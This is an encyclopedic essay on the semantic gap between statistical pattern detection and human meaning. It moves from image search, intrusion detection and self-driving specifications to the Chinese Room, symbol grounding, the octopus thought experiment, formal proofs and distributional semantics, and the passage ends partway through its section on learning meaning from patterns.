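# The Semantic Gap Between Statistical Pattern Detection and Human Understanding in AI

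## What the semantic gap is

The *semantic gap* is the difference between what a system can compute from data and what the same data mean to a person in a given situation. The term comes from research on image search. A program can find photographs of sunsets fairly easily, because a sunset often appears as a large orange disc near the centre of the picture. Lamps are much harder to find because their designs vary so much that no single colour or shape identifies them, though a person searching for both would hardly notice the difference in difficulty.

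The term has since spread to computer security, self-driving car engineering and arguments about chatbots. Those who use it usually argue that if artificial intelligence (AI) works on statistical patterns while people work on meaning, then people should check AI systems' decisions and overrule them where necessary. The term has at least four meanings, and the strength of the argument depends on which one its author intends.

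### Image search

The sunset and the lamp come from Smeulders, Worring and colleagues (2000), in *Content-Based Image Retrieval at the End of the Early Years*, a review of 200 references on how to search pictures by what they show. They define the semantic gap as the mismatch between the information that a program can extract from a picture and "the interpretation that the same data have for a user in a given situation". If one journalist wants a photograph to go with a broad story and another wants something handsome to fill a space, the same picture can be right for one and useless for the other. Its meaning depends on the user's purpose, which the pixels do not record. Smeulders and colleagues blamed most of the disappointment with early search systems on a failure to recognise this.

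Programs of that period described a picture by its features, numbers that summarise colour, texture and local shape, and treated two pictures as similar when their numbers were close. This can work surprisingly well. A rule that groups pictures with certain shades of blue in their upper part will separate outdoor scenes from the rest of a collection. The rule works because air scatters sunlight and makes the sky blue, but it contains nothing about air, light or sky. It relies on a *surface pattern*, a regularity in the symbols or pixels themselves. A person searching the database wants pictures with similar meanings, but the database can only find pictures with similar numbers, which are sometimes similar in meaning too.

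The review distinguished the semantic gap from the *sensory gap*, which lies between an object in the world and the description a computer derives from a recording of it. Because a photograph flattens a solid scene, two different objects can produce the same image. A chair can hide the part of a lamp that would identify it, and the lighting and camera position affect the image in ways that have nothing to do with the object. A person who had only the photograph would lack the missing information too. The semantic gap would remain even with a perfect recording. In medieval painting, for example, the colours and relative positions of objects have symbolic meaning, which an exact record of every pigment would not capture. The distinction matters because missing input and a lack of understanding can produce errors that look the same.

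The width of the semantic gap depends on the collection of images. In a *narrow domain*, appearances vary little and predictably, as in frontal photographs of faces against a plain background or lithographs under white light. Numerical descriptions of these images correspond closely to verbal ones, and a designer can build in a model of what a face looks like. When the faces are in a street crowd, the light, angle and clutter all vary. In a *broad domain*, nobody can predict the limits of the variation, even among pictures that mean the same thing, and one picture may allow several readings. The broadest domain Smeulders and colleagues identified was the internet.

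Attaching keywords to thousands of pictures by hand is expensive, the keywords are rarely complete, and some requests can't be put into keywords. The review concluded that programs would have to learn from examples.

### What learning from data did to the gap

*The New Associationism* (2026) summarises machine learning as finding and exploiting statistical patterns in data. To build a program that recognises lamps, a programmer collects many pictures with the right answers and chooses a formula with many adjustable values, the *weights*. The programmer writes no rules about lamps. The formula gives an answer for each picture, another formula, the *loss*, measures how far those answers are from the right ones, and the computer shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. After many rounds, the programmer freezes the weights and tests the resulting *model* on pictures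 not used in training. In deep learning, the formula is a neural network, a stack of layers that each transform the output of the one below, so training produces the features as well as the final answer.

Nothing in this procedure refers to what the programmer had in mind. Any pattern that lowers the loss will do. If nearly all the lamps in the training pictures stand on bedside tables, the table may serve as well as the lamp, and the loss will not show the difference. (Researchers call such a pattern a *shortcut*: it predicts the right answer in the training data for the wrong reason.)

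Early deep learning made image search better at finding particular buildings but did not narrow the original semantic gap. *Content-based Image Retrieval and the Semantic Gap in the Deep Learning Era* (Barz and Denzler, 2020) compared several methods that had marked the field's progress on two tasks: finding more photographs of the same Oxford building, and finding pictures that shared a concept, such as "lake", "sunset" or "portrait", among 25,000 Flickr photographs. The concept queries were the 3,054 pictures with a single concept label, so that the aim of each search was unambiguous. Scores on the buildings rose steadily from method to method, while scores on the concepts slipped slightly. Researchers had tuned the newer methods to match fine visual detail, which helps identify a particular building but does little to identify a concept such as a lake. Barz and Denzler concluded that the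 gap had grown, but the methods they tested were built for the narrower task, and they attributed much of the problem to the lack of an agreed benchmark for the broader one.

Their comparison came just before CLIP, a model OpenAI published in 2021 that learns from pairs of pictures and texts. One network turns each picture into a list of numbers, and another does the same for each text. Training makes the two lists more similar when the picture and text are a pair and less similar when they are not. A search program can then take a sentence and return the pictures whose numbers are closest to the sentence's numbers. *Intelligent Image Search Algorithms Fusing Visual Large Models* (2025) credits models of this kind with bridging the semantic gap between pictures and descriptions, but notes that they still have trouble finding small components.

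Other weaknesses involve how the parts of a description fit together. *Seeing Is Not Addressing* (2026) lists several benchmarks that show the limits of such models on attributes, relations and composition, such as which of two things is red or which one stands on the other. The paper examines where the weakness lies. The numbers that represent the picture may fail to capture a distinction, or they may capture it while the words of the query fail to pick it out. In both cases, the model appears to a user not to understand the request.

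Tangrams, abstract black figures all made from the same seven pieces, are a harder test. People describe them in phrases such as "spy guy walking with a flag". *TRACE* (2026) tested whether the smallest standard version of CLIP could pick the right figure out of twelve from such a description. Its first choice was right 17.76% of the time, compared with about 8% for guessing, and the right figure was among its first five choices 55.30% of the time, compared with about 42% for guessing. CLIP therefore captured some of what the describer meant, but not much. The test was close to a worst case because the model was small, had learned from natural photographs with ordinary captions, and was given no hint that the pictures were tangrams. The results are therefore weak evidence about newer models, but they do show that the difficulty has shifted since 2000 from recognizing common objects such as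 lamps to recognizing what a particular person sees in a shape.

### Intrusion detection, spam and self-driving cars

Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson (2010), in *Outside the Closed World*, applied the term to intrusion detection, the job of spotting attacks on a computer network. A common design learns what normal traffic looks like and raises an alarm when traffic departs from that pattern. The operator then wants to know whether the unusual traffic is an attack or, say, a colleague's large backup. For Sommer and Paxson, the semantic gap lies between the alarm and that answer. They used file sharing to show why this gap is hard to close. A site might forbid sharing "inappropriate" material, but the traffic records list only which machines exchanged data, when, and how much. A free operating system and a pirated film can leave records that look the same. What counts as inappropriate also depends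 on the site's own policy, which a detector cannot learn from the traffic because the traffic does not contain it, and which may differ between a university and a bank.

With Jenna Burrell (2016), in *How the Machine 'Thinks'*, the difficulty turns round, and it is the person who cannot follow the machine. Her example is a spam filter that gives each word a weight. In its simplest form such a filter computes a score for every message,

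s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ,

where xᵢ is 1 if the i-th word on its list occurs in the message and 0 if it does not, and wᵢ is the weight that the filter learned for that word. If s passes a threshold, the message goes to the spam folder. A person who reads the same message recognises a type of fraud: a stranger has a fortune to move abroad and will share it with anyone who helps. Asked for a reason, the person would point to the story and to what the writer is after. The filter's verdict has no reason of that kind behind it. It is a sum of many small contributions, some of them from words that look innocent on their own. The company that runs the filter could publish every weight, and the recipient would still not have an explanation in terms that people use about fraud.

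*Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019) places the gap earlier, at the point where engineers write down what a system should do. The paper draws on engineering, medicine, law and philosophy to examine the safety of systems that make decisions without human control. Following a 2015 definition by Bergenhem and colleagues, it defines the semantic gap as the difference between the functions people intend a system to have and the functions they manage to specify. The two differ because intentions are implicit and often ambiguous, while a specification has to be explicit. The gap is large for automated driving in city traffic because nobody can list in advance everything that may happen in a street, the driving system is itself too complex to predict, and it takes over decisions that used to rest on a driver's interpretation and sense of what is right.

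With machine learning, engineers do not have to write down what a pedestrian looks like, but they do have to show that the system has learned the behaviour they wanted, and its inner workings are hard to decipher. Burton and colleagues illustrate the problem with a hypothetical classifier that gives an 83% probability that part of a video frame shows a pedestrian. In the next frame, which no human could tell from the first, it gives the same object a 26% probability of being a human and 67% of being a road sign. Anyone who orders a pedestrian detector assumes that people do not turn into road signs between frames, but this may seem so obvious that nobody writes it into the specification.

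Their medical example, the AI Clinician, has the same structure. It recommends doses of fluid and of drugs that raise blood pressure for intensive-care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its developers intend it to help cure the patient, but the goal they can specify is narrower. The system is to choose actions with a high predicted probability of moving the patient towards better-scoring positions among 750 states. It assigns those states from 48 recorded variables and does not use the patient's history. Some losses of fluid never enter the electronic record, so the system may recommend more fluid for a patient who a doctor can see is already waterlogged.

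Designers mostly respond by narrowing the task. A self-driving car keeps to mapped districts of a city, or to certain stretches of motorway in suitable weather, with no overtaking. In image-search terms, they exchange a broad domain for a narrower one, which makes the system less useful.

The four uses have fairly little in common. In each, a system computes some quantity, but a person needs a description in terms of kinds, purposes or consequences, which the quantity does not determine. For Smeulders and colleagues, that person is a user who wants a picture; for Sommer and Paxson, an operator who has to act on an alarm; for Burrell, somebody who wants an explanation; and for Burton and colleagues, a designer who has to write down what the system is for.

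No single improvement closes all four gaps. Better models, such as CLIP, helped the user. A better model of the traffic will not help the operator much unless somebody also supplies the site's policy. Better models may even widen the gap for the person who wants an explanation, because a filter that weighs more words in more combinations may catch more spam but be harder to follow. Closing the designer's gap depends partly on people deciding what they want, since a system cannot match an intention its makers have not settled. Doctors, for example, still disagree about the balance of fluids and drugs in sepsis.

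### From image search to a claim about AI

Recent work uses the term much more broadly. In *How Causality Bridges the Semantic Gap*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) use it for the distance between numerical measurements and the meanings of the variables behind them. Once that gap closes, they write, "machines can understand the world and take actions causally". The complaint in 2000 was only that certain image search programs did not give certain users the pictures they were looking for, which anyone could check by counting how many of the returned pictures were relevant. If the gap is between machines and understanding itself, counting right answers cannot show whether it has closed, because people who agree on the count may disagree about what understanding is.

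The larger claim is now mostly about language. A *language model* is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text, usually trained further to follow instructions. Given the words "She poured the tea into the", it assigns a probability to every possible next piece, and training raises the probability of the one that came next in the source. The loss at each step is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to that piece. If p = 0.9, the loss is about 0.1, and if p = 0.01, it is about 4.6. In the further training, people judge which of the model's answers they prefer, and the developers adjust the weights to make the preferred answers more likely. *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora* (2026) points out that these judgements add a signal about whether communication succeeded, which raw text does not contain.

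A text gives such a model *form*, the observable marks of language (letters, words, their order), without what they are about. Meaning includes what the words are about and what a speaker intends by them. *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora* gives the example of an utterance that, in its setting, means "Bring me the stone slab". A listener uses the situation to work out the request from the words, but a written record of the words alone does not include the situation.

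Kennington (2026), in *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, asks students what the word "red" means. One of them usually answers that red is a colour. That gives the category red belongs to but not its meaning, which every student with working eyesight knows. The students have *grounding*, the connection between a symbol and the thing in the world it stands for, but the answer lacks it. The philosophical doubts about language models, from John Searle's Chinese Room to the symbol grounding problem, concern whether a system that has only symbols can ever understand what they mean.

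In practice, form and meaning are harder to separate than their definitions suggest. *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora* grants that the statistics of text reveal a remarkable amount about form and something about meaning. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) offers the explanation that words occur together because the things they name do, so patterns in text reflect patterns in the world. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) denies that there is a sharp boundary between form and meaning. It describes a scale with the co-occurrence of words and some of grammar at one end, and the sense of a sentence, its tone and the content of a whole discourse towards the other. On that view, calling a system a pattern detector tells us little unless we specify which patterns it detects. The view is contested, and the same paper concedes that the earlier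 findings it reviews do not cleanly separate statistical explanations from explanations based on meaning.

People tend to conflate two questions: whether systems that learn from patterns can grasp meaning, and whether the answer justifies human correction of their decisions. A spam filter that grasps nothing may still sort mail more accurately than a tired reader. A system with an excellent grasp of medicine may still recommend fluid for a patient who already has too much fluid if nobody entered the swelling in the record. The doctor's advantage in that case is that she can see the patient, but it helps only if she uses it, and Burton and colleagues warn that busy clinicians may come to rely on the system and stop questioning it. The semantic gap therefore justifies human correction only if the person who checks the decision has what the system lacks and uses it. Some reasons for keeping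 a person in charge do not depend on accuracy. One is what Burton and colleagues call the responsibility gap, where a system causes harm and nobody had enough control over it to deserve the blame.

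## The view that patterns in text cannot yield meaning

Some philosophers and linguists hold that a system trained on text works on the shapes and order of symbols and can never get from there to what the symbols mean, however much text it processes and however good its answers become. They think this gap differs from the one a dosing system has when it lacks a doctor's observation that a patient is swollen, which a nurse could type into the record. Their view predates language models. The American philosopher John Searle made the most famous argument for it in 1980, against programs with hand-written rules.

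### The Chinese Room

Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale wrote a program that answered questions about short stories. In one such story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. People asked whether he ate the hamburger say no, even though the story doesn't mention it. Schank's program could give answers like this because it had general information about restaurants. Supporters concluded that the program literally understood the story. Searle (1980) called this position *strong AI* and argued against it with a thought experiment in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*.

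Searle knows no Chinese. He imagines sitting in a locked room with a batch of Chinese writing, which looks to him like squiggles. People outside pass in a second batch, with rules in English for matching its shapes to the first, and then a third, with rules for which shapes to pass back out. They call the first batch a script, the second a story, the third questions, and what comes out answers. He knows none of this. The rules are the program, and eventually he follows them so well that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's. Step by step, the argument is:

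1. A program consists entirely of formal operations, which pick out symbols by their shape.
2. A person who knows no Chinese could carry out any such program by hand and give the answers a native speaker would give.
3. That person would still not understand a word of Chinese.
4. A computer running the program has nothing relevant to understanding Chinese that the person in the room lacks.
5. So running a program, whatever the program, is not enough for understanding.

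Searle wrote that the symbols a program manipulates have "only a syntax but no semantics". He denied that anything could understand solely because it ran the right program, but he accepted that machines can think. People are machines in his sense, and he allowed that an artefact with the same causal powers as a brain could think too, though he did not say what those powers are. He also granted from the start that the program's answers would be perfect, so no test score can count against his argument, and the argument gives no reason to expect mistakes.

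The *systems reply*, which came from Berkeley, holds that the man is only one part of a system that includes the rulebook, the scratch paper and the stores of symbols, and that the whole system understands Chinese even if he does not. Searle answered that the man could memorise all of it and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still would not understand Chinese. A defender might say that the man now houses two subsystems, one for English and one for Chinese. Searle replied that the English one knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only which squiggle follows which. He also argued that if turning inputs into outputs were enough for understanding, the man's stomach would understand things too.

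This answer assumes that whatever understands Chinese must be the man, or something in him that he would recognise as understanding. Defenders of the systems reply deny this, and each side can accuse the other of begging the question. *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* (2025) treats the argument not as a refutation but as a challenge to explain how a system could understand Chinese given that its central symbol manipulator does not. Searle also responded to the objection that neural networks have no central manipulator. As *Does AlphaGo actually play Go?* (2019) recounts, he imagined a "Chinese gym" full of people moving symbols, where neither any one of them nor the whole gym would learn what the symbols meant.

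The *robot reply*, from Yale, puts the computer inside a robot with a camera, arms and legs. Searle remarked that this already concedes that manipulating symbols is not enough, because it adds causal relations with the outside world. He then imagined himself inside the robot, receiving some symbols from the camera and passing out others that move the legs, without knowing that they do anything of the kind. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* links the robot reply to causal theories of reference, on which a word refers to a thing because the right causal chain connects them. On such a theory, it hardly matters whether the man inside knows where the symbols come from. Searle's answer therefore persuades only those who already think that the man would have to notice any understanding.

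### Learning Chinese from a Chinese dictionary

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad turned the argument into a problem that might be solved. People can read meaning into a computer's symbols, but that meaning is "parasitic on the meanings in our heads", in Harnad's words, quoted in *An Essay concerning machine understanding* (2024). In 1990 he asked how the meaning could belong to the system itself, and called this the *symbol grounding problem*.

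His illustration is a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese. Someone who looks up a word finds only more Chinese words to look up. A reader who already knows a language might decipher parts of the dictionary as a code. *Not Cheating on the Turing Test* (2022) describes the hard version, which is to learn Chinese this way as a first language. *Hidden Structure and Function in the Lexicon* (2013) explains that the search eventually leads back to words already looked up, and the reader has not learned a single meaning.

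The argument shows only that definitions cannot supply the meanings of all words, so the learner must get some of them in another way. *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008) suggests that this other way is almost certainly the ability to pick out the things that words refer to, using the senses and the body. Once a learner has enough words of this kind, definitions can supply the rest, and researchers can study how many are enough by counting.

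Harnad also proposed a remedy, which was to give the system two kinds of representation that are not symbols: likenesses of how things appear to the senses, and records of the features that all members of a category share. He expected neural networks to provide some of this. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) points out that Harnad was criticizing only the rule-based AI of his time and thought the problem could be solved, whereas Searle's argument also covered neural networks. People often cite the two together, but they lead to different conclusions about a system given captioned photographs. On Harnad's account the photographs could be a first step toward meaning, while on Searle's they are only more symbols that the system doesn't understand.

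### The octopus

Bender and Koller (2020) applied the argument to language models in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding). They define meaning as a relation M ⊆ E × I, a set of pairs (e, i) in which e is an expression and i is a *communicative intent*, something a speaker can use e to convey. Understanding means working out i from e, and conventional meaning helps with this. If a woman says that a photographer asked her to "do a Napoleon", her listener starts from what the word usually means and uses what he knows about photographers and about her to work out that she means a hand inside a coat flap. Intents are about something outside language, even if it is only a bank account or an imaginary world.

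Their in-principle argument is that a model trained only to predict strings receives expressions but never the intents behind them. Text therefore lacks the signal needed to learn how the two are related, and more of the same text does not help.

A thought experiment about an octopus illustrates this argument. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages by telegraph through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is very good at detecting statistical patterns, and over time it learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

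At first A may not notice, because much of the talk is small talk, which only needs to be coherent. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends B instructions for building one, and asks how it went. O has never seen a coconut or a rope, but it has noticed that these words appear in similar contexts to "mango" and "nail", and that B used to answer such messages with "Cool idea, great job!", so it sends that. A may well be satisfied, but only because she assumes the reply comes from a friend who has read her instructions. Finally, a bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. O has no idea what she is talking about, and Bender and Koller say it would fail the test here, if A survived long enough to notice.

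"Climbing towards NLU" (Bender and Koller, 2020) concludes that a system trained only on form has "a priori no way to learn meaning". Such a system does learn a reflection of meaning in the form, which is useful in applications. The paper also cites evidence that children do not seem to learn language from form alone either. Dutch-speaking children who chose to watch German television did not pick up German from it, and English-learning infants learned to distinguish Mandarin sounds when a person in the room spoke them, but not from recordings. This is good evidence about children, but weaker evidence about a system trained on far more language than any child hears.

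Searle said that a system could give perfect answers without understanding. Bender and Koller in effect say the same, but they also predict that a system trained only on form would eventually reveal its lack of understanding.

### What became of the examples

In December 2019, Bender and Koller gave the bear problem to GPT-2, a language model from OpenAI, to see how a real O might do. One of its suggestions was to "Take one stick and punch the bear, and then run faster to the store." They also had it complete the phrase "Three plus five equals". Four of its five attempts gave a number: seven, six, ten and five. They thought no pure language model could do this sum.

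Current chatbots can add three and five and usually give sensible advice about bears. Bender and Koller's examples are therefore dated, though they were never premises of the argument. Arithmetic was an odd choice because text is full of sums with the answers written next to them. O, the octopus in their thought experiment, had only two islanders' messages to learn from, while a model trained on much of the internet has presumably processed a good deal of wildlife advice. The catapult example remains, because it stands for anything so new that nobody has written about it. Bender and Koller argued that people form new intents all the time, so O would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. This holds only if a statistical learner can do nothing more than memorise pairs, and their opponents think it can do more.

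Two of their other examples come closer to the principle. In one, a model learns from all the Java code on a public website, without seeing what any program does when it runs, and then has to run one. In the other, a model trains on English text and unconnected photographs, and then has to say how many dogs in a picture are jumping. Bender and Koller call these tests intentionally ridiculous. Nobody would expect the model to pass, because the training data leave out what the test is about. Current systems can attempt both tasks, but their developers have generally supplied what was missing, so their success does not contradict the argument.

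Researchers had begun to train translation programs on separate texts in two languages, with no example translations. Bender and Koller granted that if such programs became as accurate as ordinary ones, this would seem to contradict their conclusion that patterns in text cannot yield meaning. They then suggested that accurate translation might not require understanding. That position is consistent, but anyone who takes it no longer treats good performance as evidence about whether a program understands.

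### Parrots and their readers

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender et al., 2021) gave the view its popular name. A *stochastic parrot* is a system that reproduces the statistical regularities of language without understanding it ("stochastic" means governed by probabilities). *Asymmetric Communication* (Fenoglio, 2026) summarizes the accompanying warning that treating fluent text as evidence of understanding or authority poses risks to knowledge and society.

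If the parrot means nothing by its words, the sense that readers find in them must come from the readers, as A supplied the sense of "Cool idea, great job!". Searle had already written that the intentionality computers appear to have, meaning the property of being about something, lies in the minds of those who program and use them. There is good evidence that people readily attribute minds to machines. In the 1960s, they credited ELIZA, a very simple chatbot, with understanding and empathy. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) proposes the term *linguistic pareidolia* for this habit, after the tendency to see faces in clouds. Text can likewise look like the product of a mind when it is not.

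This undermines the argument for understanding that rests on how it feels to talk to a model. It does not show that models lack understanding, since a person who sees faces everywhere will also see the real ones. Freire and colleagues accept that some psychological descriptions of AI systems may be correct. The other evidence in 2021 for the view that models are parrots was that the best ones kept lapsing into incoherence. Potts, Icard and colleagues (2021), in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, asked whether the lapses came from an inherent limit of the method or from its state of development at the time. They knew of no conclusive reason to think that such models could never understand language, or to be sure that they could.

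### What mathematics can prove about it

How convincing a thought experiment is depends a lot on the reader's sympathies. In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) tried to settle part of the question with proofs. They started from an objection to the Java example. Real code contains *unit tests*, short checks in which a programmer writes, say, that x should equal 3 at a certain point. These checks are part of the text, and because programmers mostly write checks that pass, they give clues about what the code means. Ordinary sentences such as "This cat is the cat that Mary owns" may give similar clues, if people mostly write what is true.

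The proofs give the learner more than any real text would. It can put questions to an *assertion oracle*, which correctly reports whether two expressions have the same value in a given context. With ⟦e | κ⟧ for the value of expression e in context κ, the oracle is

ℵ(e, e′ | κ) = 1 if ⟦e | κ⟧ = ⟦e′ | κ⟧, and 0 otherwise.

The learner must build a representation of each expression from the oracle's answers. A second program, which cannot consult the oracle, must then use two representations to tell whether the expressions have the same value in any context where both make sense. Merrill and colleagues count this as understanding. Their standard is weaker than Bender and Koller's, because the representations only have to preserve relations such as equality and don't have to be linked to the world.

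The learner can succeed in languages with *strong transparency*, where every expression has the same value wherever it occurs, as in plain arithmetic. To represent an expression, the learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, asks the oracle whether each one equals the expression, and stops at the first that does. That string's position in the order is the representation. The expressions 2+6 and 4+4 lead to the same string, so they get the same representation.

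This fails when a language has variables, since x may be 2 in one program and 40 in another. To prove the negative result, Merrill and colleagues constructed a family of languages, one for each whole number m and one for infinity. Each contains small programs that test whether some number n is less than M, where M always stands for that language's m. To represent the test correctly, the learner must find m. It can ask whether the test comes out true for n = 10, or for n = 1,000,000. If the answer is always yes, m may be infinite or slightly larger than the largest n tried. The learner can't distinguish these cases with any finite number of questions, so no procedure works for the whole family.

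This result rules out only a learner that is exactly right about every language in the family. A learner that had checked every n up to a billion and guessed "infinite" would be wrong only on larger numbers, which might never come up. Merrill and colleagues made no strong claims about natural language, though they expected it to be harder than code. They also modeled meaning as depending only on the surrounding text, so "the dog" could not refer to whichever dog is in the room.

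The situation in the room is the subject of the more recent theorem in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora*. Let M be what a speaker intends (here a variable, not Bender and Koller's relation), U the utterance, and C the context, which covers everything except the utterance itself. The listener's uncertainty about M after hearing U has two parts:

H(M | U) = H(M | U, C) + I(M; C | U).

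The first part is ambiguity that would remain even for someone who knew the situation. The second is what knowing the situation would clear up. If there are K possible meanings, the chance p of recovering the right one from the utterance alone obeys

p ≤ 1 − [H(M | U) − H₂(p)] / log(K − 1),

where H₂(p) is the uncertainty of a yes-or-no event with probability p. Suppose a builder's shout of "Slab!" could mean four things, all equally likely. The uncertainty is 2 bits, and the formula puts the ceiling at one in four, as common sense would. No amount of training text raises it, because the missing information is not in the utterance.

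But the theorem limits what a sentence can carry, whoever reads it, so a human reviewer who sees only the words on the screen faces the same limit as the model. That limit rises when some of the context is included as text, as when a chatbot receives the earlier part of a conversation.

### Borrowed meaning

A recent restatement grants that models often get things right and asks where the success comes from. Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, compare two routes from a question to a claim about the world, using category theory, a branch of mathematics that describes systems as objects joined by arrows. On the human route, a person consults texts and interprets them. On the other, the person writes a prompt, a model produces output, and the person interprets that. For a person in situation h, the output is sound if

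P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h),

which means that every proposition the person takes from the output is one that a well-informed reader could have drawn from reliable texts. If Alice asks what photosynthesis needs, "light and carbon dioxide" is sound, though it leaves out water. Adding "soil" makes the answer unsound, and Floridi and colleagues count that as a hallucination.

The diagram has one more arrow, directly from people to the world, which stands for experience. Models have no such arrow. The people who wrote the training texts had seen snow, picked things up, and answered to others for what they claimed, so their words already had meaning. A model uses the traces this left in the text. It learns that people write "Paris is the capital of France" in certain settings, which Floridi and colleagues distinguish from learning that Paris *is* the capital. On their account, models get around the symbol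 grounding problem, rather than solve it, by working on material that people have already grounded.

This is a persuasive explanation of why text-trained models are so useful. The formalism does not prove the rest, because Floridi and colleagues included an arrow for experience for people but not for models, and they justify that choice only in prose. Soundness also does not measure understanding. When a customer-service chatbot at Klarna, a payments company, answered a programming question, they scored the answer as a failure even if the code was right, because nothing in the company's own material supported it. Their advice to trust models only where soundness demonstrably holds, and to verify the output elsewhere, is sensible whatever one thinks about grounding.

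Fenoglio focuses on the person who receives a model's output. He argues that a claim has standing when whoever makes it takes on a commitment that others can challenge and must bear the consequences if it fails. In his account, a language model does none of this, so only the receiver enforces correctness, only people are accountable, and an output counts for something only if people take it up. More capable models raise the stakes but do not change these roles. No behaviour could show otherwise, which Fenoglio says is deliberate, because his criterion concerns a position in a social practice and not an ability. He leaves open whether future institutions could give a machine such a position. If he is right, somebody has to answer for what a model's output leads to, but his argument does not address whether that person would decide better than the model.

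### Whether it is still form alone

Much of the disagreement is about what meaning is, which no experiment will settle. Bender and Koller define meaning as a link between language and something outside language. This definition leads almost directly to the conclusion that language by itself does not contain meaning. Supporters of *conceptual role semantics*, who hold that meaning comes from how internal states relate to each other, reject the definition, so they do not reach this conclusion. Floridi and colleagues reply that human concepts have their roles only because experience and social practice ground them, which the other side also disputes.

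The other premise, that the system gets only form, is an empirical claim, and it is less true now than it was in 2020. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) uses "LLM" (large language model) for models that may handle images, computer code and commands to tools as well as language. It defines agents as systems that act, observe the effects, and adapt what they do next. An agent that runs a program and reads the error message has the inputs and outputs that were missing from the Java example. Training on captioned photographs supplies the link missing from the example of the jumping dogs. Bender and Koller said that O could not pick a coconut out of a row of objects, but a model like CLIP can often do something close to that with photographs.

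Human feedback adds less, because a preference for one answer over another does not spell out what anybody meant.

People who hold the view disagree about how much these changes matter. Bender and Koller had already excluded such systems from their argument, saying that a model given other data besides text could conceivably learn meaning to the extent that the data represent what speakers intend. Searle would see no change, since the man in his imagined robot already had a camera. Floridi and colleagues agree with Searle. They write that a digital photograph is a representation that people made with a device, so a model that matches it to a word has only connected one representation to another, and they say the same of a robot's sensor readings. An opponent can answer that eyes also send the brain signals, not the objects themselves. Floridi and colleagues say that human perception is rich,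 continuous and tied to action in a way that processing image files is not. This is at least a difference of degree, and they concede that philosophers still dispute whether enough of these qualities could ever amount to grounding.

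## The view that meaning can be learned from patterns

A reader who meets an unfamiliar word in several sentences can usually work out roughly what it means without a dictionary or seeing the thing itself. People who think a machine could learn meaning from patterns start from this ability. They accept that a model trained on text receives only strings of symbols, but they think those strings give it more than bare form to learn from, because people wrote them about a world they live in. They are divided among three quite different theories of what a model would need in order to mean anything.

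### Coffee, tea and cars

In the 1950s, the linguists Zellig Harris and J. R. Firth argued that the contexts in which a word appears are a guide to its meaning. *The Vector Grounding Problem*, by the philosophers Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière, connects language models to this idea, the *distributional hypothesis*. It holds that words people use alike tend to mean alike. To turn it into arithmetic, suppose someone counts how often three words occur near "drink", "cup" and "engine" in a small collection of text:

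| | drink | cup | engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| coffee | 8 | 6 | 0 |
| tea | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| car | 0 | 1 | 9 |

Each row is a *vector*, a list of numbers that can also be drawn as an arrow, here in three dimensions. Two words count as similar if their arrows point in nearly the same direction, which the *cosine similarity* measures:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|).

The top line multiplies the two rows entry by entry and adds the results, and |a| is the length of arrow a. For coffee and tea, the top line is 8×7 + 6×7 + 0×0 = 98. The lengths are 10 and about 9.9, so the similarity is about 98/99, or 0.99. Coffee and car share only the context "cup", so their top line is 6×1 = 6 and their similarity is 0.07. With counts like these, 1 means two words have the same mix of contexts and 0 means they have no context in common. Dividing by the lengths keeps a rare word from looking different just because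 it is rare.

The program groups coffee with tea and separates both from cars, although nobody told it what a drink is. It has found almost nothing about how coffee differs from tea, which matters to a customer ordering one of them. Opposites are a worse problem because words like "hot" and "cold" appear in much the same sentences, so the program treats them as similar. The counts also ignore word order and give "bank" a single row whether the text is about rivers or money.

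Language models overcome some of these limits. They learn their vectors during training instead of deriving them from counts. They also compute a new vector for each occurrence of a word from the words around it, so "bank" in a sentence about a river gets different numbers from "bank" in a sentence about a loan. The vectors have many more dimensions, and directions in that space can be informative. *Meaning without reference in large language models* (Piantadosi and Hill, 2022) cites work in which word vectors placed things along scales such as small to big and safe to dangerous.

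### What prediction rewards

Predicting the next piece of text is harder than counting neighbouring words, and supporters argue that it rewards a model for keeping track of what the text is about. Suppose a story reads, "Jon moved the key from the drawer to the tin. An hour later he needed it, so he opened the". Both containers have just been mentioned, and keys are more often in drawers than in tins. A model that relied on such associations might give "tin" a probability of 0.3, for a loss of about 1.2. A model with an internal record of where the key was could give it 0.95, for a loss of about 0.05. Because training reduces loss, over many such stories it favours a model that keeps these records.

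Shortcuts also lower the loss. The rule "choose the container mentioned last" works for Jon's key too, without tracking the key at all. That rule fails when the story goes on to mention a third container that Jon never touches, and a large, varied collection of text has plenty of stories like that. But a model might learn a slightly better shortcut instead of tracking the key. The argument is therefore a reason to expect some tracking, but only examining a trained model can show how much.

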